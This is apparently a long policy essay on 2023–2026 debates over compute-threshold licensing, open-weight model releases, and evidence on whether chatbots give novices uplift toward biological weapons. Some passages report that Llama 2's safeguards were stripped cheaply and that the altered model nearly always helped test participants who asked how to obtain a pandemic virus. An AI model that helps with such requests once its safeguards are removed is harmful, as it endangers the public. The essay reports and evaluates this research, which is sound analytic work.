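Ethics researchers often wanted the same laws as the safety advocates, though for different reasons, but developers of open-weight models objected to the laws themselves. In 2023 several AI safety groups proposed requiring a licence to build any model above a certain size, and some wanted to stop developers from publishing the weights of such models. A few of the proposed thresholds were low enough to cover Llama 2, which thousands of programmers were already using.

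### What the groups proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for licensing. Its 24 contributors worked at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that users find ways around safeguards, and that models spread quickly. Meta had offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, but within a week people had posted the weights online.

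The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the rules, possibly through licences. A government could license only a model's release, or its training as well, since a model can be stolen before release. The paper reserved licensing for "the highest-risk AI activities" and said it might burden developers in 2023 out of proportion to the danger. It also warned against rushing, because good tests for dangerous abilities did not yet exist.

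The paper did not commit to a threshold. It mentioned 10²⁶ FLOP as one possibility, which was perhaps more than anyone had yet used to train a model, and suggested exempting everything below the threshold so that small and academic developers would know whether the rules applied to them. An appendix addressed the possibility that somebody could download an open model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and train it further until it exceeded the limit. To close this loophole, the paper suggested "minimal requirements" for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude smaller, which means from 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP upward.

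In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had brought large net benefits so far, but expected some models in the near future to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They wanted developers to assess the risks before release, including what a model might do after others retrained it, and to consider releasing it in stages or giving outside researchers supervised access. Governments would enforce this through liability, fines or licences if the stakes were high enough.

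Both papers were mainly about future models, while the campaign groups proposed limits that would cover existing ones. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn collected their proposals in a January 2024 post that Ben's Bites (2024) republished. The Center for AI Safety had suggested to a federal agency that a "powerful AI system" might be any model trained with 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3. The Future Society, a think tank, wanted developers of models above the same threshold to be able to withdraw them after release, which is impossible once the weights are published. Jeffrey Ladish, who ran a group that demonstrated dangerous abilities to policymakers, had called for the government to prevent the release of Llama 2.

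The Center for AI Policy, the lobbying group that Green-Lowe later ran, changed its thresholds several times. When it launched in August 2023, it counted a model as frontier AI if the model met any one of several criteria, such as 80 billion parameters, a trillion training tokens or a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. By the end of the year, according to 1a3orn, the group was discussing a "high risk" category that began at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85 per cent on MMLU, in which it would not have allowed open release.

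The Center for AI Policy published a full bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), in April 2024. It proposes permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The centre explained some of the thresholds that July in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024). Developers would have to submit a full licence application for models at or above 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would have needed only advance registration and basic benchmark tests. In less than a year, the centre had moved its strictest published demands from models like Llama 2 to models larger than any Meta had released.

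### Why compute, and why weights

A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but can ask how much compute the developer plans to use. Anderljung and colleagues also argued that compute is a simple, objective measure, that models trained with more of it tend to have broader and deeper abilities, and that it tracks the developer's ability to pay for compliance. They estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $100 million in computing alone, and a company that can spend that much on a training run can afford lawyers and auditors.

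That last advantage disappears at lower thresholds. At the same price per operation, 10²³ FLOP would cost about $100,000, which a university department could afford. A licence that adds 1 per cent to the cost of the larger model could cost ten times as much as the smaller model itself.

The argument about open weights concerns what happens after release, when anyone with the skill can strip out a model's safeguards or train it to do something new without the developer knowing. The Center for AI Policy noted that researchers had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $200. It complained that Meta seemed to have run its safety tests for Llama 3.1 only on the version with safeguards, even though people can change open weights.

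Defenders of open release often compare it with open-source software, where many readers find flaws and everyone benefits from the fixes. Seger and colleagues thought the comparison misleading, because flaws in a model are harder to find and fix than flaws in ordinary code, and people who want to exploit them have reason to keep the old copy. They wrote that open release has no "undo" function. This is also true of harmless models, so it doesn't by itself justify a limit. But releasing a dangerous model by mistake would be permanent, so the case for a limit depends on how likely such a mistake is.

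### Which models fell above each line

By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per training token, the largest versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 took:

Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta released these models a year apart, and the later one took 45 times as much compute. The same calculation works for other open-weight models whose developers published both figures.

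| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
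| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion in use at once | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so only those 37 billion count when calculating its training compute.

| Line (FLOP) | Who suggested it | Models in the table above it, end of September 2023 | A year later |
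|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Center for AI Safety | Llama 2 70B, Falcon 180B | Llama 2 70B, Falcon 180B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | Center for AI Policy, late 2023 | Falcon 180B | Falcon 180B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10²⁵ | Upper end of the open-release requirements that Anderljung and colleagues considered; also the line in EU law | None | Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10²⁶ | Anderljung and colleagues, as an option; Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, for a full licence | None | None |

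Not every proposal would have banned models above its compute threshold. The Center for AI Safety's proposal, for example, set requirements for powerful systems, and it was 1a3orn who concluded that no open developer could meet them. Still, the table supports 1a3orn's main complaint. Some advocates were telling worried programmers that nobody wanted to restrict the models they were using, which was false for proposals that set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP.

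The table also shows how quickly a threshold that looks reasonable can become low. In September 2023 only one model in the table was above 3 × 10²⁴. Within a year Meta had released two more, and Llama 3.1 had also passed 85 per cent on MMLU. If Congress had adopted the Center for AI Policy's late-2023 criteria, it would have capped American open models a little below GPT-4's level.

### What a threshold measures

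Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the fullest criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. She was one of the 24 people listed on *Frontier AI Regulation*, so she knew the case for them. In "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy", she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed number to be useful. For example, she noted that much smaller models outperformed Falcon 180B within a year, including Llama 3 8B, which took about a fifth of the compute. If governments must have a threshold, she preferred that they adjust it to keep up with current models and combine it with other measures of risk.

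Three developments have weakened the link between training compute and ability.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the compute. A reader of *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group's 2023 launch post, calculated that if the compute needed for a given result halves every year, then after ten years 10²⁴ FLOP will do what originally took 10²⁷. On the same assumption, a developer in July 2026 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from July 2023 with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

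Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to improve small versions of Llama and Qwen, a Chinese family of open models. The small models became much better at mathematics. Their training compute barely rose, because the compute used to train R1 did not count towards their total.

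The third change came in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and 100 times as much if it first produces 99,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra reasoning may make the answer far better, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

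Anderljung and colleagues had seen the efficiency problem in 2023 and suggested a threshold that falls over time by a formula. This would catch the growing number of capable models that a fixed threshold would miss, but it is harder to defend politically because a threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover students and hobbyists. The reader who did the 10²⁷ calculation favoured a falling threshold, but thought the Center for AI Policy should admit that it would probably affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. That was hard to reconcile with the advocates' usual assurance that their rules would affect only a handful of companies.

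Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who worked on AI governance, gave the best reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is "an imperfect proxy for risk" and said regulators should use it as a first filter, not as the sole basis for deciding what a developer must do. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine whether anything further was necessary. Regulators would update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly calls thresholds imperfect but one of the best options available.

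This answers Hooker only for some laws. A developer whose harmless model is wrongly caught by the filter loses some time on a form and a set of tests, whereas a law that forbids open release above the same threshold would deprive everyone of that model. So the reply works well for a duty to report and for the lower tier of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, but badly for the same group's plan, a few months earlier, to rule out open release above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter can't catch.

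### Whether open weights added danger

In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues accepted that nobody can recall released weights or monitor how people use them. But they argued that the case for restrictions depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as web search. To measure it, a researcher has to specify who would do what with a model, how easily they could do it without one, what defences already exist, and how hard it would be to strengthen them.

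Showing that an open model can write a convincing fraudulent email does not show that the model makes fraud worse. A criminal could write the email himself or get it from a closed model by lying about its purpose, and spam filters may stop it whichever way it was written. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed published studies on several kinds of misuse and found that most had failed to consider at least some of these alternatives and defenses, so the evidence did not settle the case for or against open models. The most heated argument was about biological weapons.

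Marginal risk is the right thing to measure for a model that already exists, but it is less helpful for Seger and colleagues' question of what to do about a future model that nobody can test yet. Much of the dispute was about which side had to prove its case. If researchers must demonstrate harm before the government can act, the evidence may come only after the weights are public, when it is too late. The opposite rule could justify restricting almost any new model, since almost any might turn out to be dangerous.

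Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought the restrictions were the greater danger. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that if AI does become extremely powerful, whoever controls the few licensed models could become "more powerful than any state", with everyone else at their mercy except criminals willing to steal a copy. Anderljung and colleagues, who had thanked Howard for his comments on their paper, also worried about the concentration of power. They proposed that governments watch for abuses of market power and widen access to low-risk AI. Neither side could show which danger was larger. People who expected attacking with a powerful model to be much easier than defending tended to favour restrictions, while people who feared monopoly or tyranny more tended to oppose them.

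A year later, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) recommended that legislators regulate systems rather than models. Howard argued that a set of weights does nothing until somebody builds it into a product or tool, and that the law should apply to whoever does that. This would suit a bank that uses an open model to assess loans, but would do little about a terrorist or a hostile government, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules that apply before release.

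In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, published its own assessment, which Biden's executive order had called for. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. The finding came from a Biden administration that had taken the advocates seriously and had no tie to the open-source lobby. Advocates could fairly say that the assessment did not rule out future restrictions, but it did not support limits on the models then available.

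### How open-model developers became opponents

The first real clash over these proposals came in the comments under the Center for AI Policy's launch post. The centre had said they would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Developers of open models replied that nearly every language model of the previous six months had been trained on at least a trillion tokens and would therefore need a licence. One counted 3,276 models with "Llama-2" in their names on the sharing site Hugging Face and asked whether the government was going to review them all. Another predicted that an agency reviewing thousands of harmless applications would either become a hated nuisance or approve everything without looking.

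The centre replied that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but that the government needed the power to say no "well before" one could. It had set the MMLU criterion at 70 per cent because Llama 2 scored 68.9, which made Llama 2 the best open model people could use freely under that criterion. It was reluctant to give up the government's ability to stop the best open model from improving. It did then change its wording and revise the criterion for training data. But the developers had learned that the group had not checked which models its first definition covered, and that it saw limiting open models as a purpose of the law.

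The centre also said in the same discussion that it had consulted people in AI governance before launching, and that some senior ones were pessimistic about the project, for reasons that included political blunders and polarisation. One commenter said LessWrong had once been a "big tent" for people with very different views on the danger. He thought the campaign for regulation was driving out everyone who did not expect disaster soon. Those people could have explained to the advocates what a trillion tokens meant in practice.

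By January 2024, 1a3orn was calling on open-source developers to organise their own lobbying before "the better organized 'anti-open source' movement" obliterated them. He compared its members to the environmentalists who had blocked nuclear power and so, in his view, harmed the environment. That summer, AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* warned of an "anti-open-source precedent". IBM and Meta had founded the alliance of companies, universities and research groups in December 2023. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined Hugging Face and the non-profit research group EleutherAI in a letter to the bill's sponsor (Mozilla, 2024). The three groups supported the bill's aims but wanted changes to protect open-source developers.

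Meta, IBM and Andreessen's firm had commercial reasons to oppose such rules and would probably have done so whatever the threshold. EleutherAI and the volunteers who adapted Llama 2 at home had much less money at stake, and they gave the companies' campaign the support of independent experts who believed what they were saying, which it could not easily have bought. Some people in the AI safety field later thought that its hostility to open models had also helped to turn "effective accelerationists", at first mostly anonymous Twitter users who wanted faster AI progress, into an organised political force, though nobody has a good way to measure that. In the summer of 2023, the advocates could have campaigned for a better option that Anderljung and colleagues had just published, which was to require reporting and tests above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a firm exemption below. Those rules would have affected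 no open model for at least a year.

### Open weights and blocking powers in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that the White House saw these models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, as a threat to national security and considered a ban. The commerce secretary met AI companies to discuss how American open models could catch up. Nvidia, Microsoft and many others signed a letter in favour of open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Mowshowitz, who thinks open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, dismissed the signatures as free publicity, but they do show how risky it had become for an American company to oppose open weights in public.

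The strength of the Chinese models counts heavily against the early American proposals. A licence requirement in the US would not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing V3. A Chinese law with a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered it either, because V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Kimi K2, a leading Chinese open model of July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ by the same rule of thumb. The American proposals would only have left Americans with worse domestic models to choose from. Advocates can rightly answer that the danger of a model doesn't depend on who publishes it, and that China's releases are an argument for an international agreement, but the groups that wanted to stop Llama 2 were lobbying in Washington for a national law.

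The high threshold has lasted better. In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Restrepo (2026) notes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that officials could adjust the threshold by rule as the technology changes. Anderljung and colleagues had floated the same threshold three years earlier, and the power to adjust it offers a way to deal with the drawback they had identified.

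Critics remained suspicious of the bill. According to Mowshowitz, the first analysis he saw concluded that it would not kill open source, but called it awful anyway because a regulator could move the thresholds. He found this exasperating, since no law can both deal with catastrophic risk and promise never to restrict an open model. The critics' fear is understandable, though, because some of the advocates who now supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had once supported thresholds hundreds of times lower, and had said those too would affect only a few companies.

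Amodei made the most prominent change of position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained why Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but did not know what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, hoping the information would lead to better rules later.

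"However, now the risks are clearly here," he wrote. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find weaknesses in software had alarmed banks and governments. He wanted government to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An independent body would have to test each model above a compute threshold, which the essay did not specify, for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism. Harsher measures might follow if AI became more like nuclear material than aircraft.

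Apart from the four named dangers, this is close to what Anderljung and colleagues outlined in 2023, so Amodei's essay supports both sides of the old argument. The advocates were right that governments would need such a power. Amodei thought governments could not have used it well before they knew what to test for, and Anderljung and colleagues had given much the same warning. His account also suits a company that avoided binding rules while it was growing and that sells access to closed models in competition with free ones. A power to reverse a release would do little about an open model, so a regulator would have to judge open models before publication, and more strictly than closed ones.

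Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was much more cautious than the essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. He thought a dangerous model might be harder to stop under the draft than under existing law. Anthropic promised to revise its wording on state laws.

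The draft also revived the dispute over compute thresholds by setting its own at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the House bill. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks opposes most regulation of AI, but the arithmetic supports his objection. Even at the prices Anderljung and colleagues used in 2023, a training run of that size would have cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

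## Early evidence on AI and biological weapons

In 2023, many advocates of limits on open-weight models chose biological weapons as their example of the harm such a model could do. If a chatbot could coach a novice through making a pandemic virus, withdrawing the model later would not undo the damage. The evidence that chatbots could do this was thin, and critics say advocates made it sound much stronger than it was.

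### Two studies with no search-only group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave general advice on obtaining them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models would make it accessible to people with little laboratory experience. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process, and described their work as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments".

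Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues reported a larger test in October 2023, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, asked two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic, and were told to make their bad intentions obvious. Meta's own version usually refused, while a version altered to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had all the necessary information, though one came very close. All but one said the altered version was much more helpful.

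Neither study had a group that used only a search engine, so neither could show whether the chatbots added anything. Gopal and colleagues compared two groups of answers, but both came from chatbots. Their test showed that someone could remove a model's safeguards and get franker answers, which matters only if those answers are better than what the same person would have found online. They replied that models make even public information quicker to find and easier to understand. That is plausible, and they could have measured it by giving some participants a search engine and a time limit.

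The gap was visible at the time. Although Sandbrink took the danger seriously, his *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, from June 2023, the same month as the classroom paper, called it an open question whether current models taught such subjects better than search engines did. The classroom exercise could easily have included a fourth group of students with only a search engine.

### How the claims spread

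In November 2023 the blogger 1a3orn traced every citation about biological risk in the paper on open release by Seger and colleagues, and described the results in *Propaganda or Science*. A surprising number led back to the classroom exercise. Others led to self-described speculation or to statements by AI companies that gave no data.

Other groups also cited the exercise. The Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks cited the classroom paper for its claim that systems like ChatGPT could give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. Press coverage was even less careful. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* quotes a Vox headline that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy".

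In July 2023, Amodei testified to the Senate that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI could already fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them within two to three years if progress continued and developers added no safeguards. He based this on Anthropic's own tests, in which biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models. Anthropic called the effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and kept the data private.

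This was much more careful than the Vox headline, and it included a date by which people could check it. But senators had no way to examine the evidence, and the man presenting it ran a company that sold closed models. 1a3orn accepted that Anthropic's statements were "more than zero evidence" but thought they were far too little to base a law on.

### The dispute over 1a3orn's critique

1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that open models make biological weapons easier to build. The model has to supply information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and a lack of information has to be what stops them from building a weapon. If 99.9 per cent of the difficulty lies in equipment, materials and practical skill, then a model that teaches perfectly removes only 0.1 per cent of it. The first test is a version of the marginal-risk argument that Kapoor and colleagues later made about open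 models in general.

He also objected to a revision of the Gopal paper. The team had trained the altered model on published virology papers, and critics pointed out that its knowledge might have come from them. The revision stated that this training had made no appreciable difference, but reported no experiment to support the claim.

His most serious accusation was about Open Philanthropy's funding. It had funded SecureBio, the biosecurity group where several of the researchers worked, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the institute that published the paper on open release. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had either paid, through an unlucky oversight, for studies that could not answer the question, or had got the footnotes it wanted. An employee of another group it funded replied that Open Philanthropy had almost never told his organisation what to work on. The case of RAND, an American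 research institute, is better evidence against the second explanation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, and in January 2024 RAND published a study that found no effect.

Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* defended Seger and colleagues by pointing to a footnote in the paper where the team said they did not claim that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn admitted that he should have paid more attention to the distinction between current and future models. But he thought the paper used it inconsistently, since it made factual claims about models that might be years away but recommended that governments act soon.

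Another defence, from a SecureBio employee, was that people who study pandemics often know things they think would be dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of their reasons. That fairly explains leaving out details, but not the missing search-only group, whose result the researchers could have published as a single number. One of Gopal's co-authors agreed with the central criticism that, without that group, the paper did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. He stood by its warning about future models.

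### The first controlled studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND study in which twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts in biology and security scored the plans on paper from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to use.

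The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), came out the same month and describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse questions. All participants answered written questions on five stages of making a biological weapon. Accuracy on a 10-point scale was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but according to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that.

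A small trial can easily miss a large effect, but people on both sides sometimes read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

1. Suppose 10 per cent of people can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and a chatbot doubles that to 20 per cent.
2. Researchers test 50 people with a chatbot and 50 without. On average, 10 people succeed in the first group and 5 in the second.
3. With those results, a standard test gives p ≈ 0.16, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers report no significant difference, although the chatbot has doubled the number of successes.
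4. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 4 percentage points worse to 24 points better.

A trial of this size would fail to detect the doubling about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 200 people in each group.

RAND's study had twelve teams, and its published scores imply a confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. That rules out a large improvement but not a smaller, useful one. RAND nevertheless announced in a press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate the findings, since the teams had only written plans. Mouton and colleagues also found that a team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a chatbot, which makes a small effect even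 harder to detect.

OpenAI concluded more carefully that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement. It also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and suggested that laboratory access and skill were more likely to be the obstacle. That supported 1a3orn's second test. Some advocates took the results well. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* said it was important to publicise the negative result because its writer thought she had passed on earlier claims in effective altruism's newsletter.

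### What later models could do

By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were no longer confident that their models could not help people make biological weapons. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make them. In a small trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for people who had only the internet. OpenAI added similar safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies called the safeguards precautions and said they had no definite proof of the danger.

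Models had also overtaken specialists on written tests. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8 per cent of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about solving laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested models on longer tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models matched or exceeded experts. In one case, a model's instructions worked when a robot carried them out in a laboratory.

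None of this shows what a novice can do at a laboratory bench. The best evidence on that comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for making a virus, without teaching them how. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

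Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

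The trial's results fit Amodei's forecast poorly. Two years after he testified, the best models had not turned novices into competent virologists, even without safety filters. But his forecast extended to three years, and Active Site did not test the models of 2026.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an important planning step right. They found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The rest had often failed to because a model gave them bad advice. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29, so poor manual skills may have been less of an obstacle than the trial first suggested. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and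 think a new trial might find a larger effect, which is reasonable but untested. They work for SecureBio and with RAND researchers, so they are continuing an argument their organisations began in 2023.

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The difference is far too large to be chance, and the 2023 papers lacked this comparison. However, the study measured the accuracy of novices' answers, not whether they could make a virus.

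Specialists disagree about how reassuring the gap is. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) says the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still calls the evidence from laboratory tasks mixed. That month Anthropic also disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases show that the company now has something to watch for, but ambiguous experiments by trained scientists are very different from a novice building a weapon.

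The advocates' 2023 claims therefore have to be judged separately. The suggestion that chatbots had already put pandemic viruses within reach of untrained people had no support when they made it, and the results of the 2025 trial make it very hard to believe. The warning that later models would give expert-level help was early, but it has come true for written and computer-based work. Amodei's stronger forecast, that AI would fill in every missing step within three years, remains unproven. The classroom exercise was poor evidence of future danger, though the advocates who cited it for that purpose turned out to be largely right about the danger.

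### The survey of AI researchers

Advocates also relied heavily on a statistic about AI researchers. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from people's inability to control AI. In a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they compared this to boarding an aeroplane after half its engineers have warned of a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

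The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17 per cent replied. The question was worded differently for different people, and the answers varied with the wording.

| Survey | Replies | What the researchers estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
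| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | Chance that human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Chance that inability to control AI causes it | 10% |

The numbers of replies are for each whole survey, and fewer people answered any one of these questions. Harris and Raskin used the version with the higher answer and left out disempowerment, which a person could survive. The answers to the two versions are also inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The researchers were evidently guessing, and a median of 10 per cent should not be treated like an engineering estimate.

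The low response rate would bias the result upwards if worried people were more likely to reply. If half of the 17 per cent who replied put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but only a quarter of the others would have, the share among everyone invited would be 0.17 × 50 + 0.83 × 25, or about 29 per cent. Nobody knows whether the others differed in this way. AI Impacts tried to reduce the problem in the 2023 survey by revealing little about the survey's content in its invitations.

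The later results broadly support the advocates. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cited, the share was above half. "Half of AI researchers" was a careless description of a real and lasting finding. It would have been accurate, and alarming enough, to say that a large minority of the researchers who replied saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

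### Whether officials lost trust

The best direct evidence that overstatement damaged the advocates' credibility is a letter that six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, sent in December 2023 to the agency setting up the American AI Safety Institute. They complained that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not faced enough criticism from outside experts, much as 1a3orn had a month earlier. The leaders wanted the agency to hold researchers to normal scientific standards before funding them.

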